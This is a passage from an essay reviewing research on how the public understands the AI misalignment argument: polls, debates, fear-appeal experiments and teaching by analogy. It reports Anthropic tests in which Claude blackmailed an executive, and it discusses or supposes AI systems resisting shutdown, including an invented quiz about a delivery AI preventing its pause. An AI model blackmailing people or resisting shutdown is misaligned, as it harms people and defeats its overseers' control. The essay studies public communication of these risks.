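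It is also reasonable to lower an estimate after hearing an objection. Ingrid, the economist, objects that conquering the world is a hugely inefficient way to do almost any job, and a newcomer who becomes less worried after reading this has responded to a reason. One reader of AI Impacts' results proposed following each counterargument with a reply, which would help people see where the disagreement lies. The replies might also raise people's estimates again, but that rise would be justified only if the replies were good. For some of Grace's objections, such as how hard a takeover would be, anyone replying honestly has to admit that the basic argument doesn't settle the question.

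### More detail about the danger

Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes studies and tools about reasoning, tested whether people become more worried about an issue when they read more about it. Travis M. explains in *Study Report* that in October 2025, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 issues, from deepfakes to the possible suffering of AI systems. The researchers picked 200 of them at random to read a one-sentence definition of each issue. The other 203 read the same sentence followed by a longer description with examples.

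The longer description of superintelligence illustrates instrumental convergence with an AI told to make as much money as possible. It goes too far in treating resistance to being stopped as automatic. A reader could easily conclude, as Colin might, that every capable system resists being switched off.

People who read the longer descriptions were 0.14 points more concerned, on a scale from 0 to 4, which is small enough to be chance. Random assignment makes this a fairer comparison than the one between AI Impacts' polls. Travis M. takes it as evidence that a lack of knowledge is not the main influence on concern about AI, and also reports that people who said they knew more about AI were no more or less worried than the rest. (The link that Field found between familiarity and concern was about knowledge of AI safety research, not of AI in general.)

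We can learn little about the misalignment argument from the 0.14, because it is an average over all 16 issues. If the longer text had raised concern about superintelligence by a whole point and left the other 15 unchanged, the average would have risen by only 0.06. The one-sentence definition had also warned readers that such an AI could shape civilisation in ways harmful to humanity. The longer version mostly added reasons, and people can learn the reasons for a danger without becoming more worried about it. The study varied the amount of detail and did not compare a frightening version with a hopeful one.

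Field's readings, which took AI experts less than five minutes, had no clear effect on opinion either.

### An hour at Harvard

A longer exposure to the argument produced a larger change, at least among people who had chosen to attend. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and another 13 taking questions. One of the objections Kestin had collected beforehand was that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human data, which is close to Grace's point about faces.

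In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and could match the answers of 89 people. The average estimate that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, and the median had moved up only one range from 40–60%. Most people (61%) didn't change range.

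Those who had known least beforehand moved most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

In all, 29 people moved up and 6 moved down. If moves in either direction were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur only about once in 8,500 tries, so random variation between the two surveys can't explain the rise. The result for experts is weaker because it rests on two people, and chance alone would produce it one time in four. The experts were also self-described, and the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, when an hour of new material might have made people's earlier knowledge seem smaller.

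A sign test can't show why people changed their answers, and the study had no control group, such as an audience at a talk on another subject who answered the same questions twice. Some people may have raised their answer because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who plainly hoped they would. The answers were anonymous, which reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or skip the second, the rise would look larger than it was. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and started out far more worried than most AI researchers. The speaker and the moderator also ran the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems, but a team with no stake in the talk would be better placed to repeat the study.

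Confidence also rose, most among people who had heard only a little before. Kestin and Soares suggest that this reflects greater clarity. It might, but nobody asked the audience to explain anything, and people can feel confident about an argument they have misunderstood. Nadia, the hotel manager, said "I get it now" after her lecture and then proposed making AI safe by leaving out its feelings.

A public debate in June 2023 gave both sides equal time. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued against Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell that AI research and development poses an existential threat. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand. Munk Debates (2023), which organised the event, reported that only 3% had changed their opinion by the end, all away from seeing a threat. A yes-or-no vote is much cruder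 than seven ranges, though, because someone who went from 90% to 60% would have voted the same way twice. If the 3% is the difference between the two totals, more people may have switched, with changes in opposite directions cancelling out.

### Eight weeks of argument

An hour may not be long enough to change a settled view. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, had already tried a much longer exposure, bringing together specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records, to discuss threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side moved the other much in four months, even though they had incentives to share their best arguments. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster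 put it at 0.38%.

The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that this was because many participants had not really come across the arguments before, and could not take them in over a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. The institute designed a second project partly to test the theory that doubters need better teaching.

In April and May 2023, the project paid 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants to work only on AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well and could explain it clearly. The sceptics read a series of essays making the case for concern and put questions to specialists, including some from the AI company DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two summarised each other's views. The median sceptic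 spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% during the debate, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six gave the response of governments and the public to AI as their reason, rather than anything a sceptic had said. GPT-4 had come out that March, and the news may have changed estimates more than the debate did.

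Small changes in belief are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated.

The two sides could nevertheless describe each other's case. In a survey at the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. As reasons for worry, the sceptics mentioned the difficulty of alignment, the speed of progress and instrumental convergence, much as the worried group did. One sceptic, summarising the worried group's case, wrote that the sceptics had given no convincing reason to dismiss instrumental convergence. The worried group mentioned the sceptics' arguments that killing everyone is hard and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical.

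### Would better teaching close the gap?

A sceptic who can state the other side's arguments after 80 hours and still gives an estimate of about 0.1% is evidence against the theory that doubt comes only from poor explanation. The worried group didn't come round either, so anyone who takes the sceptics' failure to do so as proof that they hadn't understood would have to conclude the same about the worried group.

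The study does not rule out that some newcomers doubt the argument because they have misread it. The institute chose participants who disagreed strongly and wrote good explanations of their forecasts, so they were probably less likely than most people to misread anything. The study also had only 22 participants. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding moderate, and allow that there may be a deeper level of understanding than the ability to summarise. Some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

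The groups still disagreed largely because some of their forecasts differed. Both expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the worried group. But the median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. They were much closer on the chance that AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Many of the sceptics did not regard the risk as negligible, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

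The two groups also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. The sceptics distrusted long chains of reasoning and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Explaining step 3 again would not settle this disagreement. The sceptics said that demonstrations would shift their views, such as a test showing that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But the groups' forecasts implied that learning the results of such tests by 2030 would narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

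The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts from the 2022 project were about equally accurate on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, so their record so far doesn't show which group to believe. Both groups underestimated how soon an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters expected it in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

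### A proper test of comprehension

None of these studies measured comprehension well. AI Impacts asked people whether they understood the argument, but people who have misread an argument will usually say they understand it. Asking for a summary is a better test, although people can repeat phrases they don't understand. One sceptic in the institute's project wrote that instrumental convergence was "possible, perhaps likely, under certain preconditions". The sceptic may have thought hard about the preconditions, or may only have been repeating a phrase heard on many video calls.

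A better test would ask people to use the argument. These questions are invented, but they would be simple to set:

- A delivery firm tells an AI system to get every parcel out on time, and plans to pause it on Friday for repairs. According to the argument, why might the system have a reason to prevent the pause, and what else would have to be true before it tried?
- Which discovery would do most to weaken the argument: that AI systems feel nothing, that engineers can reliably read a trained system's goals, or that very capable AI is a century away?
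- What is the best objection to the argument, and which step does it affect?

A good answer to the first question would mention that the pause makes parcels late, and that the system must pursue its goal fairly persistently, know about the pause and be able to interfere. On the second question, Colin and Tomás would probably both choose feelings, although one dismisses the danger and the other is certain of it. Priya, the doctor, would correctly choose the ability to read goals. The third question is mainly for people who accept the argument, since doubters already get plenty of practice at it.

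Researchers could also ask each side to write the other's case, mix these essays with genuine ones, and see whether readers who hold the view can tell which are genuine. This test is harder to pass by repeating phrases.

In a randomised experiment on teaching, the researchers could give the comparison group an unrelated text of the same length, then test both groups. The markers should not know anyone's p(doom), and the researchers would ask for probabilities separately, in the same format each time.

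If comprehension rose sharply and estimates hardly moved, misreading could not explain much of the doubt. If both rose, misreading might have been holding the estimates down, although some readers might have deferred to a confident text. The researchers would need to look at individuals as well as averages, because better teaching might make Colin more worried and Tomás less, and the two changes could cancel out.

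## Experiments on messages about catastrophe

Suppose Nadia's teacher had opened the first lesson by saying that AI could kill everyone. Some people who are themselves worried about AI would call this a mistake, because they think that "doom backfires". Strictly speaking, a message backfires only if it moves people in the opposite direction from the one intended, not if it changes nothing. People who say that doom backfires may mean any of five things:

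- People who hear about catastrophe think it less likely than they did before.
- They trust the message, or whoever delivers it, less than they would trust a calmer one.
- They stop caring about the harms that AI does now.
- They believe the warning but do nothing about it.
- They come away thinking that the argument claims something it doesn't.

A lecture on extinction might make Tomás more worried but leave him still certain that AI will want revenge and no more likely to write to a politician. Raising worry, correcting a misconception and prompting action are separate effects, so evidence about one is not evidence about the others.

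### Does belief fall?

Research on political facts popularized the idea of a backfire. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, gave students mock news articles, some of which included a correction. Conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had. Other researchers had trouble replicating the effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people. None of the corrections backfired, even though they chose the kind of divisive issues on which a backfire seemed most likely.

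Those experiments tested factual corrections, whereas a warning about extinction is a frightening forecast. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2011) tested a closer case in *Apocalypse Soon?*. They suspected that people who believe the world is just would find dire warnings about global warming hard to accept, because a catastrophe would punish children who had done nothing wrong. In their first experiment, 97 students read an article about global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Students with a strong belief in a just world became more sceptical about global warming after the terrible ending. A second experiment, with 45 people, gave a similar result. This was a backfire in the strict sense, but it affected only some people, and both samples were small.

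Much larger experiments on AI have found that such messages shift belief in the intended direction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening paragraphs about AI in the style of the *New York Times*, so that all would read alike. One group saw five items about AI threatening humanity, a second saw five about present harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. People who read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was less certain.

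Johanna Roniger used whole articles in an experiment for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Roniger randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One group read nothing, and the other three each read an article explaining that powerful AI might cause a catastrophe because people misused it or it got out of control. The fear version covered only the risks, the hope version emphasised promising work on reducing them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope. The fear article raised people's ratings of existential risk most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article.

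Roniger's results also give some idea of whether the fear article backfired with a minority of readers even though average perceived risk rose. On a scale from 1 (extremely low risk) to 7 (extremely high), 2% of the control group chose 7, compared with 9% of those who read the article. The share of readers choosing 1 was only a third of the control group's, so the article can't have driven many doubters to dismiss the danger altogether. A few people may still have moved down the scale, perhaps including Feinberg and Willer's believers in a just world.

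A third experiment gave people much more to read. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed answers from 815 Americans with no background in computer science. Most read neutral articles, but 97 read seven or eight pages about catastrophe, taken from a paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on tests in which its model Claude blackmailed an executive. Everyone gave their opinions before and after reading.

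The 97 readers' views of AI's effect on society became less favourable by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are under two hypotheses. The data on views of AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times as likely if the true change was nonzero as if it was zero. For safety testing, the data were 37 times as likely.

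Among people who had read about catastrophe, agreement with statements about loss of human control fell by 0.14 points. This does not establish a backfire, because the result was inconclusive and the questions had changed. Before reading, people judged fairly mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards, the statements included the much stronger claim that people may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in all five groups, and the catastrophe group had the smallest drop. Among readers of neutral articles about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, it fell by 0.29 or 0.41 points, depending on the version. Among readers of articles about recommendation systems, it fell by 0.69 or 0.75.

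The catastrophe articles seem to have raised concern about losing control relative to the other groups. Some of the gap may have arisen because people who had just spent half an hour reading about how Netflix suggests films pictured a film recommender when asked whether people could turn AI off. The comparison with people who read about language models is fairer, but those gaps are smaller, and the smallest, 0.15 points, could easily be chance.

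These three experiments used different texts and questions, and none found that a warning made people on average think catastrophe less likely. The fall in AI Impacts' first poll came after people had read unanswered counterarguments, so it is not evidence that the danger itself put them off. Warnings may still backfire among particular kinds of people, but there is little evidence that they backfire with a typical audience.

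### Does credibility fall?

The second claim has more support. Roniger's participants found the fear article less credible than the others, even though it raised their estimates of the risk most. Roniger's analysis suggests that fear raised the estimates more than doubts about the article lowered them. A message can therefore persuade people of a danger while making them trust its writer somewhat less.

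It is less clear that fear itself caused the distrust. The fear article was the only one of the three that left out what people were doing to reduce the risk, and a careful reader might have trusted it less for that reason. Roniger wrote the articles and used only one of each kind, so any other difference between them could also have affected the results. Roniger describes the dissertation as highly imperfect, with too many tests and too few firm hypotheses. A better experiment would vary the tone and the amount of information separately, with several articles of each kind.

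*Appeal to fear in health care* summarises three reactions to alarming messages that Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified in 1953. People may stop paying attention, become aggressive towards the communicator and reject the arguments, or avoid the message by forgetting it or playing down the threat. Field's AI experts found the dramatic reading slightly less convincing than Russell's explanation, which is only a weak hint of a similar reaction.

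Warnings may also lose credibility over the years. If a teacher says that AI will probably kill everyone by 2030 and it doesn't, former students may distrust the next warning, even if that one is better founded. An hour-long experiment can't measure this effect. The misalignment argument doesn't include a date, so a teacher can explain it without risking credibility in this way.

### Do warnings crowd out present harms?

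Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test the third claim, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Distraction Argument. They asked how capable AI was of causing present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the second and third experiments, they also asked how likely these harms were within ten years and how significant their impact would be.

One result from the second experiment favours crowding out. People who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale than the control group did. This difference would be clearly significant on its own, but Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, and with that many tests, some will look significant by chance. After they adjusted for this, the P-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 limit.

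A P-value of 0.051 is almost exactly as good as one of 0.049, so missing the 0.05 limit by a thousandth is not a good reason to dismiss the result. A better reason for doubt is that Hoes and Gilardi asked the question again in their third experiment, with 4,800 participants instead of 3,000, and found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction. The P-value they report implies that the third experiment is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, a range that excludes the earlier fall of 0.42.

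The other measures also provide little evidence of crowding out. In the first experiment, people who read about existential threats rated AI's ability to cause present harms 0.18 points higher on a five-point scale. In the second, they rated those harms as more likely, but the difference was not significant after the adjustment. Perhaps a warning about one danger makes people more suspicious of AI in general, which would also raise their concern about present harms.

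The impact rating may have been lower because participants rated how significant a harm would be if it occurred, and losing a job may seem less significant to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. That reader could still think job losses likely and want the government to act. The second experiment also differed from the third in that half of its participants were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind instead of all of them.

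People in the third experiment considered AI much more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and considered present harms much more likely, whichever five headlines they had read.

A rating scale, however, lets people give high marks to everything. Editors have limited space and donors have limited money, so they have to choose. Talk of extinction could divert their attention even if it doesn't divert that of ordinary readers. To find out, researchers would need to follow news coverage, research grants and legislation over several years.

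### Do people believe the warning and do nothing?

Polls have found that many people think extinction is likely without making AI a priority, but a poll can't show whether a warning would lead them to act. Public health researchers have studied for decades whether people act on "fear appeals", messages that describe a threat in order to change behavior.

According to a leading theory, the extended parallel process model, a frightened person can respond in two ways. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* calls these danger control and fear control. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung may control the danger by quitting, or control the fear by deciding the picture is propaganda. To steer people towards danger control, a message has to offer a solution. According to *Misinformation lingers in memory*, an early meta-analysis by Kim Witte and Mike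 Allen found that fear appeals can change behaviour as long as people believe they can protect themselves.

*Appealing to Fear*, a much larger meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), combined results from more than 27,000 people. Fear appeals improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, somewhat less than the advantage of refutation texts. The messages worked better when they told people what they could do, and when they recommended doing something once, such as getting vaccinated. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

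*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old dispute over this conclusion, which intensified again after the psychologist Gerjo Kok and colleagues argued that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, America's public health agency, favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

Researchers usually measure what people say rather than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. In that study, people saw a flipchart about tetanus with or without a frightening element, and the two groups were equally likely to get vaccinated.

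Results from health campaigns could overstate how much action a warning about AI would produce. Someone who fears tetanus can book an appointment and be protected within a day, but people who fear misaligned AI can write to a politician or join a campaign and still reasonably doubt that one more letter will change what AI companies do. The results also suggest a remedy, which is to include something readers can do and explain honestly how much difference it could make.

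Roniger's results fit this idea. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the three were too small to distinguish from chance. People who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation, but believing that regulation would work seemed to matter even more. The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Readers of the fear and hope articles were also somewhat more willing than the control group to look for information about AI risks and start conversations about them.

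These were all statements of support or intention, which required no action from the participants. Hoes and Gilardi gave people in one of their experiments the chance to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but they did not report the result in their main article. Research on climate change comes closer to measuring action.

### Sharing bad news and planting trees

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. These included provoking negative emotions about climate change, making the problem feel closer, and asking people to write a letter to a member of a future generation. A control group read a passage from a literary text.

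Negative emotion raised people's willingness to share information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other approach tested. Sharing takes one click, so the researchers also set a task that required some effort. Participants could search up to eight pages of numbers for certain combinations, and the researchers paid to plant a real tree for each page completed. The negative emotion group planted fewer trees than the control group.

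This seems to support the fourth claim, since gloomy people spread the word but did less work. But three other interventions also reduced planting, and not all of them were gloomy. One was an invitation to work together. Another, the letter to the future, had raised support for climate policies more than any other intervention. The third, making climate change feel closer, had raised belief in climate change the most.

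The four interventions that reduced planting also took the longest. People who take online surveys have limited time and patience, and someone who has just written a letter may not want to search through pages of numbers. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, while five of the other interventions appeared to increase planting. They caution that this may not apply to actions that take little time, such as donating money. Gloom may have discouraged people, but tiredness could account for at least part of the drop in planting.

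The results provide no evidence that gloomy messages reduced belief. On average, every intervention either increased support for climate policies or had no clear effect on it, but the increases were small and largely limited to people who were not already sceptical about climate change.

### Last out of six themes

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which ranked messages about AI, is the best-known evidence against talking about extinction. The researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, and people picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their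 representative.

Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's abstract overstates the result when it calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

A ranking can't show that a message backfired, because some theme has to come last. If all six themes persuaded some people to sign a petition, with jobs persuading 12 in every hundred and extinction 5, extinction would rank last but would still have helped. The ranking would look the same if all six themes put people off signing and extinction put off the most. To tell these cases apart, Trippenbach and colleagues would have needed a group that saw no message, and a count of how many people in each group signed.

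The ranking is still useful to a campaigner who has room for only one message, but it depends on people's predictions about themselves. Focus groups gave a reason to doubt those predictions, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain. Each theme also had only three messages, which is too few to represent it. The average for mental health was pulled down by one unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. The other two were chosen as best about as often as worst.

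Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want that message to fail. But they were arguing for a strategy in which campaigns start with everyday harms and later extend the resulting laws to larger ones, and they present the survey as validation of it. Researchers with no stake in that strategy should repeat the test with a control group.

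### The appeal to terror management theory

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the weakness of extinction messages partly through terror management theory, which holds that people need defences to bear the knowledge that they will die. *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* describes two kinds of defence. While people are consciously thinking about death, they may push the thought away, for instance by turning off the news, or tell themselves they are not at risk. Once the thought has left their conscious minds, they defend themselves less directly, by holding more tightly to their culture's values and their self-esteem.

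If this is right, a person who reads that AI could kill everyone might reject the message to avoid the fear. Trippenbach and colleagues even suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with such a message. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the theory applies to AI.

The evidence for the theory is also in dispute. In a standard experiment, some people write about their own death and others about something unpleasant but harmless, such as dental pain. After a few minutes of distraction, they judge something that challenges their values, such as an essay criticising their country. The theory predicts that the people who wrote about death will judge it more harshly. A meta-analysis of 277 experiments found a moderate average correlation of 0.35.

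More recent work has been much less favourable. In *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) combined 64 results on a narrower prediction, that what people do after thinking about death depends on which social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, but when the researchers corrected for flexible analysis and for journals publishing successful experiments more readily than failed ones, their estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15. In *Are we truly special and unique?*, Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019) repeated one well-known experiment with 128 volunteers and found no evidence of the effect.

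*Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports five more failures. The first experiment is especially relevant because 47 of its 203 participants wrote about all human life suddenly ending. Others wrote about their own death, losing all their friends and family, or dental pain. Everyone then set bail for an imaginary person arrested for prostitution and rated the author of an anti-American essay. The theory predicts higher bail and lower ratings after people think about death.

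People who had written about the end of humanity did not rate the essay's author significantly differently from those who had written about dental pain. People who had written about their own death gave the author an average of 3.55 out of 7, and everyone else gave 3.56. In one further analysis that took age into account, the end-of-humanity group rated the author more harshly than the own-death group. That result only just reached significance and was one of many comparisons, so it may well be due to chance. The pooled effect across all five experiments did not differ significantly from zero.

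Treger and colleagues don't conclude that the theory is false. They recruited many of their participants online, and people who do paid surveys at home may not think about death as deeply as students in a laboratory. But campaigners also reach people online, often for a few seconds, so an effect that depends on quiet reflection would explain little about how the public reacts to their messages.

Even if the effect is real, an experiment about patriotism does not show that people will deny a danger. Denial would come from the immediate defences, which should show up when people are questioned straight after a warning. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by Roniger did this and found that belief in the danger had risen. However, their participants had agreed to read the material, while people at home can switch off the news. A fairer test of avoidance would offer people a choice of articles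 and record how many chose to read about extinction.

Polls give another reason for doubt. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite surveys in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, which would be odd if people were incapable of thinking about it. Extinction may have ranked last for a simpler reason, such as people thinking that job loss is more likely or that they can do more about it.

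### Do people come away with a misreading?

Experimenters have tested the fifth claim least, although it matters most to a teacher. A frightening message can change a belief it wasn't meant to change. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a vaccination study in which Nyhan and colleagues showed people pictures of sick children to emphasise the danger of disease. The pictures increased belief in the false claim that vaccines cause autism. Perhaps they made people think of other frightening ideas about children's health.

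A catastrophe message could have a similar effect on Colin, the lift repairer. He already believes an AI would need feelings to turn on anyone, so if a warning convinces him of the danger, he might conclude that AI has feelings. He would then be as worried as Tomás for much the same mistaken reason.

Hou and colleagues came close to testing this. They showed people a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, both before and after the participants did their reading, and asked for a short description each time. They used a language model to count phrases that describe AI as if it were human. People who read about catastrophe used more of these phrases afterwards, and the researchers call the evidence for this increase strong.

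Their figures don't support that description. The Bayes factor was 2.671, so the data were less than three times as likely if there was a real change as if there was none. In an appendix, Hou and colleagues treat values between one third and 3 as inconclusive and require more than 10 for strong evidence. In the next paragraph of their results, they call a slightly larger factor, 2.893, weak. The picture also changed between the two descriptions, and the second conversation may have been easier to describe in human terms.

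A real rise wouldn't prove that readers had misunderstood anything either, because the count included ordinary phrases such as "the chatbot explains the policy". Colin could write that and still be sure that the chatbot feels nothing, just as people say that a car refuses to start.

In their main experiment, Hou and colleagues tested whether human-sounding language affects what people think about AI. They took neutral articles about language models and recommendation systems and made two versions of each. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. The 718 participants each read one version and answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

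The wording made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For loss of control, the data were about seven times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had one. The evidence was weaker for language models alone, favouring no effect on 7 of the 13 measures, and loss of control was among the inconclusive ones. Hou and colleagues point out that small effects could build up over years of reading about AI that "thinks" and "decides".

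This gives teachers some reassurance that an occasional "wants" or "tries" won't suddenly change a class's opinions about AI. It doesn't settle whether such words cause misreadings, because Colin might agree that people could lose control of AI whether he pictured an angry machine or one carrying out a badly chosen task.

Hou and colleagues checked that people had read the articles, and excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine questions right. The questions on the catastrophe articles asked, for example, what Claude had threatened to reveal and what "goal drift" meant. A reader could get them all right and still believe that Claude blackmailed the executive out of spite. Also asking "Would an AI system need feelings to have a reason to do what Claude did?" would have helped to reveal this misreading.

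## Analogies for misaligned AI and how they are understood

A reader who thinks Claude blackmailed the executive out of spite is reasoning by analogy, using knowledge of human blackmailers to fill in what they don't know about AI. Teachers of the misalignment argument also use analogies, comparing AI or its makers with apes, evolution, a paperclip factory, a child who inherits a company, and nuclear weapons. Each comparison can make part of the argument easier to grasp but can also give newcomers an idea the teacher didn't intend.

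### Matching parts by role

*Structure-Mapping* (1983), by the psychologist Dedre Gentner, sets out a leading theory of how analogies work. A learner matches the parts of something familiar, the source, with the parts of something unfamiliar, the target. Relations between the parts carry over to the target, but the parts' own qualities, such as the wetness of water, should not. When a teacher compares an electric circuit to water in pipes, voltage corresponds to pressure and a resistor to a narrow stretch of pipe. The learner can then infer that raising the voltage increases the current, just as raising the pressure increases the flow of water.

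Learners also draw conclusions that the teacher hasn't mentioned. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, calls these "candidate inferences". Once people have matched the parts of the source and the target, they assume that whatever else is connected to those parts in the source also holds in the target. These inferences can be wrong, so learners have to check them. For example, someone who is told that electricity flows like water might infer that it pours out of a cut wire, although the current actually stops.

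People find an analogy easier to follow when the corresponding parts look alike, and harder when similar-looking parts have different roles. This could make AI analogies confusing, because humans stand for the AI in three of the five. In the comparison with apes, for instance, humans stand for AI and the apes stand for us. A newcomer may well look for the humans in the story and take their side. A teacher can check for this by asking who stands for whom.

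Surface likeness also affects which analogies people think of for themselves. Gentner describes an experiment in which people had to argue a case by analogy. The situation they were given had the same underlying structure as a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film in their argument, compared with 30% when it didn't. A newcomer who hears about an AI system resisting shutdown is therefore more likely to think of a film about robots than of a committee that nobody can disband, although the committee may be the better comparison.

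### Bridging from one case to the next

Many students believe that a table does not push up on a book lying on it. They accept that a compressed spring pushes back, but don't see how a table is like a spring. John Clement, who studies science teaching, connects the two with intermediate cases. The sequence in *Facilitating conceptual change using analogies and explanatory models* begins with a hand pressing on a spring, moves to a book on a flexible table, and ends with a book on a solid one. Stephens and Clement call the starting point an "anchoring case", a situation in which the students' intuition is already right.

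Brown and Clement (1987) interviewed 21 high school students who had never studied physics, 14 of whom denied that a table pushes up on a book resting on it. They divided the 14 into two matched groups. One group read a bridging explanation, and the other read a more standard explanation with examples. The bridging group did significantly better on the book problem and on new problems, and rated their explanation as easier to understand and believe. Fourteen students is a very small sample, but Clement (1993), in *Using bridging analogies and anchoring intuitions to deal with students' preconceptions*, reports that students taught whole lessons of this kind in three areas of mechanics also gained much more than a control group.

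Brown and Clement warn that an example the teacher finds compelling may mean nothing to the student. Even a student who finds it compelling may not see that it resembles the problem in the lesson.

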